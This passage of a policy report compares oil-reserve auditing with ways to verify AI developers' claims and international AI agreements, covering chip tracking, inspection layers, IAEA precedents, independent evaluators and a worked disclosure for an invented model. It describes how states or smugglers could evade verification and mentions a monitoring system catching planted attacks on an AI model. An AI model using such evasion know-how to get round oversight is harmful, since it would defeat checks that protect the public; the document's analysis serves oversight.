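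Electricity records could help investigators find hidden data centres, which, unlike most offices, draw steady power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Investigators also need the power company's cooperation, which a government trying to hide a data centre would not allow.

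Chip sales provide another way to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it is 100 times the size that satellites can usually detect.

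Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI has matched only about 15% of the chips to specific sites, though it looked only for large ones. Smuggling makes ownership records less reliable because a chip moved abroad may still be listed under its legal buyer. If smugglers had moved 2% of the 15.7 million traced chips, the records would have the wrong location for 314,000 of them. In November, the United States announced further limits on chip sales to China, which gives buyers there more reason to conceal purchases.

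### Six ways to check an agreement

Baker and colleagues write that inspectors checking an agreement must confirm both that the computing a country declares follows the rules and that the country has no significant undeclared computing. They propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. They consider only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months.

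| Layer | What it would do | Readiness | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip does | Some features are common, but none is secure enough yet | The chip's supplier or owner tampers with it |
| Devices on network cables | Compare traffic between chips with declared work | Needs research | The declared work is a disguise for something else |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research and secure sites for analysis | Inefficient work conceals spare computing |
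| Whistleblower programmes | Reward and protect staff who report violations | Could start soon | Only a few loyal people know |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies between staff accounts | Could start soon | Staff lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already exists | Secrecy prevents others from checking the findings |

A whistleblower programme works better against large projects. If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 people know, it is 18%. Small sites, which are also the hardest to detect by satellite, employ fewer people, so whistleblowers are less likely to expose them. The calculation also assumes that employees decide independently, but a government that threatens their families could keep them all silent.

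The verification layers that are ready are mostly those a government would find most intrusive, because they depend on foreign officials questioning or spying on its scientists. The technical layers could protect more secrets, but a determined state could probably get around them until researchers solve the remaining problems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether rival states could ever rely on checks built into hardware. The most optimistic experts thought such a system would need two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

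### Locating chips, limiting training and authenticating tests

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* starts with three things one government might want to know about another: where its chips are, whether it is using them for a large training run, and whether its reported test results are genuine.

Inspectors could start locating chips almost immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might instead report their own location by replying to timed messages from several servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within about 750 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

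To rule out a large training run, inspectors could account for the chips' working hours or limit the connections between chips. If each group of 128 chips could send only 1 megabyte a second to the outside, it could still send text to more than a thousand users at once. But to train a model with 100 billion parameters across several groups, each group might have to send about 200 gigabytes after every training step. That would take more than two days per step, and training needs many thousands of steps. The limit would not stop a group from training a small model on its own, and it would become less effective as developers found ways to train with less communication.

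To verify test results, the two governments could use protected areas of a chip that run only code both have approved. One would supply the model and the other the questions, and neither would see the other's material. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the tested model was the one the country used. A well-funded state might still break into current chips, and a genuine score may be weak evidence of whether a model is safe.

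Many of these technical methods need years of research, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that physical access can often replace them. An inspector who can walk through a data centre has less need for a chip that reports its own location. The timetable for verification therefore depends partly on whether states agree to admit inspectors.

### What eight proposals leave out

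Koopmanschap and Barten compared the policies in eight proposals, including the two above. They sorted the policies by whether each would stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, bring newly made chips under monitoring, or find chips that were already hidden. The proposals focus mostly on sites that inspectors already know about.

New chips would be easier to track than existing ones, because few companies can make the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, three companies make the specialised memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site. A country with its own factories would have to admit inspectors or halt production there. If this worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, although each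 year of delay in starting it could leave them more to find.

Hidden sites are harder to detect, especially if the limit on training is low. Four of the eight proposals set such a limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 10^27, a violator would need about 100,000 chips to finish a prohibited training run within a year. At 10^24, 100 chips in a shipping container could be enough. The proposal with the 10^24 limit would also require monitoring of any group of more than about 16 H100s. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed to train a dangerous model, so a limit that inspectors can enforce today may be too high in a few years.

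A violator might avoid the search by renting computers in a country outside the agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would report large training runs in advance and cloud companies would check the reports before providing computing power. This system would help only in countries that took part.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after one catches the other cheating. Both questions matter before an agreement starts. A country may refuse to limit its own AI if cheating would lead only to a complaint, particularly when the cheater could gain a lasting advantage in the months it takes to confirm a violation.

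### Lessons from nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for parts of the IAEA's system that might work for AI, without arguing for or against an AI version of the agency.

About once a year, IAEA analysts assess a country's whole nuclear programme, not just individual sites. They compare what the country reports, what inspectors find, and information from elsewhere, including news reports, scientific papers and other governments. A country that wants to hide something has to make all of these agree. Krawec studied 24 tools that the agency uses and discusses three in detail:

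| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Krawec's view of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Collect papers, patents, chip shipments and company announcements | High, because nobody's permission is needed |
| Voluntary reports beyond legal duties | Developers publish more about compute, incidents and outside audits | Medium, because companies must agree |
| Complete list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low, because no international body can demand it |

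The IAEA's database collects new material twice a day, and analysts responsible for particular countries check it. A similar database for AI would have made Reuters' work on distillation easier to repeat. It would still be selective because researchers choose what to publish, the same problem that misled Simmons about Saudi oil.

Hardware lists would let inspectors account for chips the way the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. If a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, scraps 5,000 and ends with 112,000, then 3,000 are missing. In one respect chips are easier to account for than uranium, because inspectors can count them exactly and record their serial numbers, while measurements of nuclear material always have some error.

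Even a complete count of a country's chips would not prove that it was following the rules, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a prohibited model the next. Trained models are even harder to track than chips, because someone can copy them onto ordinary storage devices without moving any chips.

The IAEA, which Krawec describes as a significant success, also failed seriously in Iraq. Its inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites during the 1980s without discovering the country's secret weapons programme, which came to light after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity. An AI inspectorate that saw only declared data centres could likewise miss undeclared activity.

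The IAEA also offers little precedent for checking the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states, so they accept inspections voluntarily and only at civilian sites they select. Neither lets the agency verify its weapons programme, and both may come to regard their most powerful AI models as military assets.

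## Which reserve-auditing institutions fit AI, and which do not

When nuclear inspectors see only the sites a government selects, the people who hold the evidence decide how much of it others may examine. The same problem recurs in the oil cases, where Saudi Arabia kept its field data secret for decades. It also limited METR's October reviewers, who could read Anthropic's risk report but could not search the records behind it.

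In both industries, a single number can bring large rewards. Shell's managers cared about the reserves replacement ratio, and OPEC members cared about the reserves that set their quotas. AI developers care about leaderboard ranks and may want to stay below a compute threshold. The definitions behind these numbers leave room for judgement, and the people who check the numbers often depend on those who report them. Oil companies pay their outside engineers, and AI evaluators usually need a developer's permission to see anything private.

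No regulator has tried most of the oil industry's remedies on AI developers, so any judgment about which ones would fit is an inference that depends mainly on how AI differs from oil.

### Where AI differs from oil

Production eventually shows how accurate a reserve estimate was, but a claim that a disaster is unlikely may never be tested. If a developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% a year and a critic puts it at 1%, ruling out the critic's figure with 95% confidence would take about 300 years of accident-free operation by one developer, or 60 years by five. Compute totals and test scores do not have this problem, because a true total exists and anyone with the right access can repeat a test.

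Models also change within months, whereas an oilfield may produce for decades. Shell's reserve figures for the end of 2002 were still worth correcting in January 2004, but an AI developer may have replaced a model before an auditor finishes examining it.

Overconfidence would also be harder to detect in AI because only a handful of developers train the most advanced models. Lee and colleagues could measure it in proved reserves because they had revisions from 66 oil companies over 11 years. Suppose an AI developer publishes ten estimates a year, each with a range that it considers 90% likely to contain the true value, but such ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time. A regulator that investigates whenever at least four of the ten ranges miss would catch this developer in about 35% of years, and would wrongly investigate a well-calibrated one in about 1%. If the regulator instead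 looked at 30 estimates over three years and investigated after at least eight misses, the chance of catching the overconfident developer would rise to 72%, but by then the developer may be using different methods and training very different models.

Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will reach tens to hundreds by 2030. That would provide more data, but each developer would probably repeat the same estimating mistakes across its models.

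### Which estimate is the cautious one?

An oil company that wants to be cautious reports a low figure. For an AI developer, the cautious direction depends on the claim.

| Claim | Main audience | Tempting error | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at mathematics or programming | Customers | Overstate it | Low |
| Skill at breaking into computers | Regulators | Understate it | High |
| Training compute | Regulators | Understate it | High |
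| Effectiveness of safeguards | Regulators and the public | Overstate it | Low |

Copying the SEC's old rule and letting developers report only the low estimate would therefore be a mistake. If a developer's low estimate of its compute is 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its high estimate is 1.2 × 10^25, reporting only the low one hides the possibility that concerns the regulator, which is that the developer's compute is above the European threshold. For compute and dangerous skills, the counterpart of proved reserves is the high estimate, which the true value should exceed only one time in ten.

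Sometimes a developer has reasons to exaggerate and to understate the same thing. It may want to impress security firms with a model's hacking skill while reassuring a regulator that the skill is limited. Similarly, El Paso gave county tax authorities a much lower figure for a gas field than it gave the SEC. A regulator can look for such gaps without access to the model by comparing a developer's safety documents with its advertisements and statements to investors.

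### What each institution would need

| Institution | AI claims it suits best | Main requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions graded by certainty | Compute, test scores | A standards body that includes people who use the figures | Adopt, but not for catastrophic risk |
| Independent evaluators | Test scores, safeguards | Someone other than the developer to choose and pay them | Adopt with that change |
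| Regular account of revisions | Compute, dangerous skills | Stable definitions and a reason for each change | Useful record, weak statistical test |
| Regulator's own technical staff | All | Power to demand data, and competitive pay | Build first |
| Liability and restatement | Compute, test scores | A legal duty to correct figures | Adopt for numbers, expect little for risk judgements |
| Filing of the outside report | Safeguards, risk reports | A record of every review that begins | Adopt |
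| Cross-checks from suppliers | Compute | Regular reports from cloud companies | Adopt, with a gap for developers that own their chips |

### Definitions graded by certainty

A developer could publish low, best and high estimates of a model's compute, with the same probabilities as 1P, 2P and 3P reserves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, already grades outsiders' estimates similarly. Nine times out of ten, a "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports.

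Even the best of these grades is too coarse for a legal threshold. With a confident estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.8 × 10^24 to 2.6 × 10^25. But a developer has its own records and should be able to give a much narrower range.

It matters who writes the definitions. When SPE defined proved reserves in the 1960s, a third of its committee came from banks and insurance companies, which would rely on the figures. The only public guidelines for counting compute that Casper and colleagues could find in early 2025 came from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large technology companies. The Forum recommended leaving out repeated operations and discarded training runs, and the European Commission later excluded both. Casper and colleagues argue that such exclusions invite "creative compliance", in which a company obeys the wording of a rule while defeating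 its purpose. A standards body that included insurers, regulators and customers might have decided differently.

Revising standards as slowly as the oil industry does would be a serious problem for AI. SPE and its partners took four years to complete the last major revision of their standard, longer than many AI benchmarks stay useful. A standard for capability claims should therefore specify which test conditions a developer must report with a score, and leave the choice of test open.

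Grades of certainty don't suit catastrophic risk. If a developer said it was 90% certain that the yearly risk was below 0.1%, later results would probably not correct the estimate, so it would look more reliable than it was. Assurance levels avoid this problem because they grade the thoroughness of an audit instead of the risk, and outsiders can assess thoroughness.

### Evaluators chosen by someone else

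Some of the best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

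The researchers tested a different system for two years. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development policy, the trial covered 473 plants, of which 233 received randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and independent agencies rechecked a random selection of their reports. In the second year, the auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy. They falsely reported far fewer plants as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution.

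The experiment changed assignment, pay and rechecking together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than risk. An AI regulator could have someone repeat a test of a capability or safeguard, but it could check a judgment that catastrophe is unlikely only against another judgment.

The payment problem is worse for AI than for oil because AI auditors have fewer potential clients. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An AI auditor paid equally by five developers would earn 20% of its fees from each and could not easily afford to lose one. If developers paid into a central fund and the regulator assigned the evaluators, a critical report would not cost an evaluator its income.

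Developers would object to showing their secrets to an organisation they had not chosen, and random assignment works badly when only two or three organisations are qualified. The regulator could let a developer reject a candidate for a stated reason, such as poor security or a conflict of interest. That would give developers some influence over the choice, but much less than they have now.

### A regular account of revisions

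Canadian oil companies have to explain each year why their reserves changed. An AI developer could likewise explain changes in the results it reports, separating those due to better testing of the same model, further training, changes of definition and errors.

The reasons for a revision are essential, because its direction alone can mislead. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Royal Dutch/Shell lowers proved reserves estimate 20%* (2004), analysts at Banc of America Securities noted that upward revisions had supplied 37% of the largest oil companies' reserve replacement over ten years, compared with 1% for smaller independent companies. The SEC's current standard treats upward revisions as a sign that earlier estimates were cautious, but the analysts took them as a sign that the large companies were aggressive. Shell's experience supports the analysts' view, since the company had raised its proved reserves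 in mature fields by switching from cautious estimates to best estimates.

Developers could also protect their track records by giving uselessly wide ranges. A predicted score of between 5% and 95% will rarely be wrong. Oil companies have a reason not to do this, because a wider range lowers their proved reserves. A regulator could give AI developers a similar reason by attaching legal duties to the cautious end of each range. For compute, that is the high end, so a developer that gave a wider range would cross the legal threshold sooner.

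With so few developers, published revisions will take years to reveal anything but gross overconfidence. Lee and his co-authors also recommend their method to estimators who want to improve their own forecasts. AI developers have an advantage over oil companies in doing this, because their staff could predict the results of hundreds of internal tests a year and learn within weeks how accurate they were. A regulator could ask to see the record of those predictions and results.

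An account every six months would match the schedule the European Code of Practice already calls for in updates on the most capable models. These updates go to the AI Office, so the main change would be to publish them. For catastrophic risk, a revision would show only that the developer had changed its assessment and why. Anthropic, for example, moved its assessment from "very low" to "low".

### The regulator's own technical staff

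The small number of leading AI developers makes statistical methods harder to use but direct review easier. Alberta's commission had few technical specialists and had to screen filings from 236 companies. An AI regulator might have ten developers to examine, though each would be far more complicated than a small oil producer.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a mostly private auditing system under government supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep AI experts, and that concentrating all oversight in one institution would be unwise. Those are good reasons not to have the state do all the auditing, but they do not rule out a small public team that reads the auditors' reports, compares developers with one another and demands the data behind doubtful figures.

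Money is a more immediate problem. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, as short of funds and reliant on outdated technology. The US government has requested $450 million for the agency in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap.

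A technical team at the regulator should still come first, because most of the other institutions produce material that only competent staff can assess. If nobody there can tell whether a revision comes from a better harness or from further training, developers can label it however they like.

### Liability and restatement

American securities law now gives investors and the SEC some power over a leading AI developer. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that the SEC had declared its share registration effective. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Like Shell, Anthropic can now face penalties and lawsuits if it misleads investors about something that matters to the value of its shares.

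So far, this has mostly produced warnings. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Anthropic warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". But a warning that something could happen gives no probability, so hardly any later event could prove it false. Shell's overstatement was easier to prove because the company had reported a number in a category that the SEC had defined.

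Registration does not mean the SEC has checked the content, either. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Ordinary shareholders will also have little direct control, because a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Shareholders who feel misled can sell or sue, but they may not want a danger disclosed if that would lower the share price.

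More liability could make developers disclose less. In 2008, opponents of publishing probable reserves raised the same concern about lawsuits. A law could reduce this risk by protecting honest estimates made with documented methods and punishing developers that fail to correct a figure promptly after learning that it is wrong. Such a rule would have applied to Shell's managers, and it would add a general duty to correct errors publicly, which the AI laws of the EU, California and New York lack.

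The duty would work well for compute totals and test scores. It would do little about a developer that called its risk "low", because a court would struggle to show that this judgement was wrong when the developer made it.

### Filing the outside report

At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that developers' documents sometimes referred to outside evaluators only in general terms and often omitted their methods. Some developers did not name the evaluators. In such cases, readers knew as little about the evaluation as El Paso's investors had known about its engineers' review.

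Under the SEC's rule, an oil company that tells investors about an outside audit must file the auditor's report. The AI equivalent would require any developer that mentions an outside evaluation to publish the evaluator's statement of what it had access to, what it did and what it concluded. This would also help with what accountants call the "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors offer a more limited assurance.

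The SEC's rule lets a company hide a bad audit by never mentioning it. An AI regulator could close that loophole by requiring developers to notify it whenever an evaluation begins, so that the regulator would notice a missing report. This requirement would also discourage developers from commissioning several reviews and publishing only the most favorable one.

Full publication could help criminals and competitors, but a short public version can still be informative if the evaluator states, as METR did, whether anything important is missing. The rule needs little new technology and few staff, so there is no good reason to wait for better evaluation methods before adopting it.

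### Cross-checks from suppliers

When several companies own an oil or gas field, each decides for itself how much of its share to count as reserves. ChevronTexaco owned four sevenths of Gorgon, Shell two sevenths and ExxonMobil one seventh. Shell counted 550 million boe. If the other two had agreed with Shell, ChevronTexaco would have counted about 1.1 billion and ExxonMobil about 275 million, but both counted none. Outsiders could not see the disagreement because the companies did not report reserves field by field. A consultant at Wood Mackenzie told Oil & Gas Journal that a more detailed breakdown would "undoubtedly" have led people to question Shell's figure at the time.

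A disagreement between partners is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that anyone made an error. Harrell told the same journal that partners often estimate the same field differently because they interpret the data differently. Different rules can also produce different figures. *The Value of Oil and Gas Reserves* (2004) mentions a debate over whether Norsk Hydro and BP could report the same reserves for Ormen Lange, a Norwegian gas field, in their American filings as in their annual reports.

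AI developers rarely own a model jointly, but many rent chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report twice a year how much compute each large customer has used. Each cloud company would calculate this from chip-hours, assuming a standard utilisation rate if it could not measure the actual rate. They designed the system for export controls and think it could start within about a year, although American export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026.

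Cloud companies would also need to share information. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one company can divide its computing among others. Even if they shared information, a cloud company knows less than an oil partner and has a commercial reason not to upset a large customer. If a developer has its own data centres, there is no cloud company to contradict its reports.

Some suppliers might help to deceive inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly put serial-number labels on dummy servers that stood in for equipment already shipped. But suppliers' records are still the best available outside check on compute, because a developer can't falsify them without another company's help.

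A competitor is the closest equivalent to a partner for checking safety claims. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested the safety of each other's models, and each has the expertise and a motive to find faults. But two companies that expect to review each other again have a reason to be lenient, so these tests can supplement independent evaluation but should not replace it.

### A disclosure for an invented model

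Suppose a developer trains a model with 80 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The six-operation formula gives 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then used reinforcement learning but kept poor records of it, and estimates that it added about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, with a range from 0.4 × 10^24 to 3.8 × 10^24. As a check, the developer reports 6 million chip-hours on rented chips as fast as Nvidia's H100. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would have performed about 8.5 × 10^24 operations, which matches the best estimate of the total.

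The developer also reports a dangerous skill and a safeguard. The true value has a 90% chance of being at least the table's low estimate and a 10% chance of being at least its high estimate. The cautious estimate is in bold.

| Claim | Low | Best | High | A year later | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7.6 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 | **1.1 × 10^25** | 1.06 × 10^25 | Omitted chip-hours |
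| Share of 200 hacking tasks that any tester gets the model to complete within a year, for up to $100 each | 42% | 50% | **65%** | 61% | Better harness, same model |
| Share of planted break-in attempts that the monitoring system catches | **85%** | 92% | 96% | 71% | New methods of attack |

The cloud company reports 7.5 million chip-hours instead of 6 million, which raises the compute figure by about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP and takes it over the European threshold. If the law had used the high estimate, the developer would have notified the Commission a year earlier, and the correction would make little practical difference.

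The hacking claim is a forecast of what other people will manage to do with the model, so later results can prove it wrong. The developer completed 40% of the tasks in its own tests and gave a range that allowed for testers with better tools. An outside evaluator later completed 61%, near the top of that range.

The monitoring system did worse than the developer's low estimate. This alone does not show that the developer was overconfident, because each range has a 20% chance of missing, and about half the time at least one of three independent ranges will miss. But the share of attacks that get through has risen from 8% to 29%, so any argument that relied on the monitoring system needs revision.

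The developer should state its overall conclusion about catastrophic risk in words, not as a percentage. It could also give the assurance level of any outside review and list the conditions under which the conclusion lapses. If one condition was that the monitoring system caught at least 85% of attacks, the new result would make the conclusion lapse, and the developer would have to make its case again.

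### Proposals modelled on accounting standards

Other researchers have looked to financial accounting for a model. The AI Disclosures Project's *One Year Later* (2025) says that American accountants standardised their best existing practices after the stock market crash of 1929. Congress then required companies to publish their finances but left the detailed rules to the profession. The project hoped to develop "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles" in the same way, but admitted that it "didn't get very far initially" because it struggled to find a standard language for a new technology. It has since become more interested in the logs and dashboards that companies already use to monitor their systems.

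In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) still argue that standard disclosures could build trust in AI as financial disclosures did in securities markets. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, doubts that companies need a new standard. Its *Investors need better information about how companies are using AI* recommends better guidance on applying existing standards, and its draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), released for testing in July, is meant to help companies decide what to include in financial and sustainability reports.

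That may be enough for a bank or retailer that uses AI. It would not help a regulator decide whether a discarded training run counts towards a threshold, because those standards weren't written for such questions. The SEC had a similar problem in the 1970s. Congress told it to improve oil companies' accounting, and it found that it also needed an engineering definition of proved reserves.

Of the claims AI developers make, those about training compute are the most like items in a company's accounts, because they describe something that has already happened and there are often invoices to check. Casper and his co-authors compare compute estimates to the "fair value" estimates that accountants accept for assets without a clear market price, as long as the company documents its method. A forecast of what users will get a model to do is more like a reserve estimate, and an accountant would need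 help from AI specialists to judge it.
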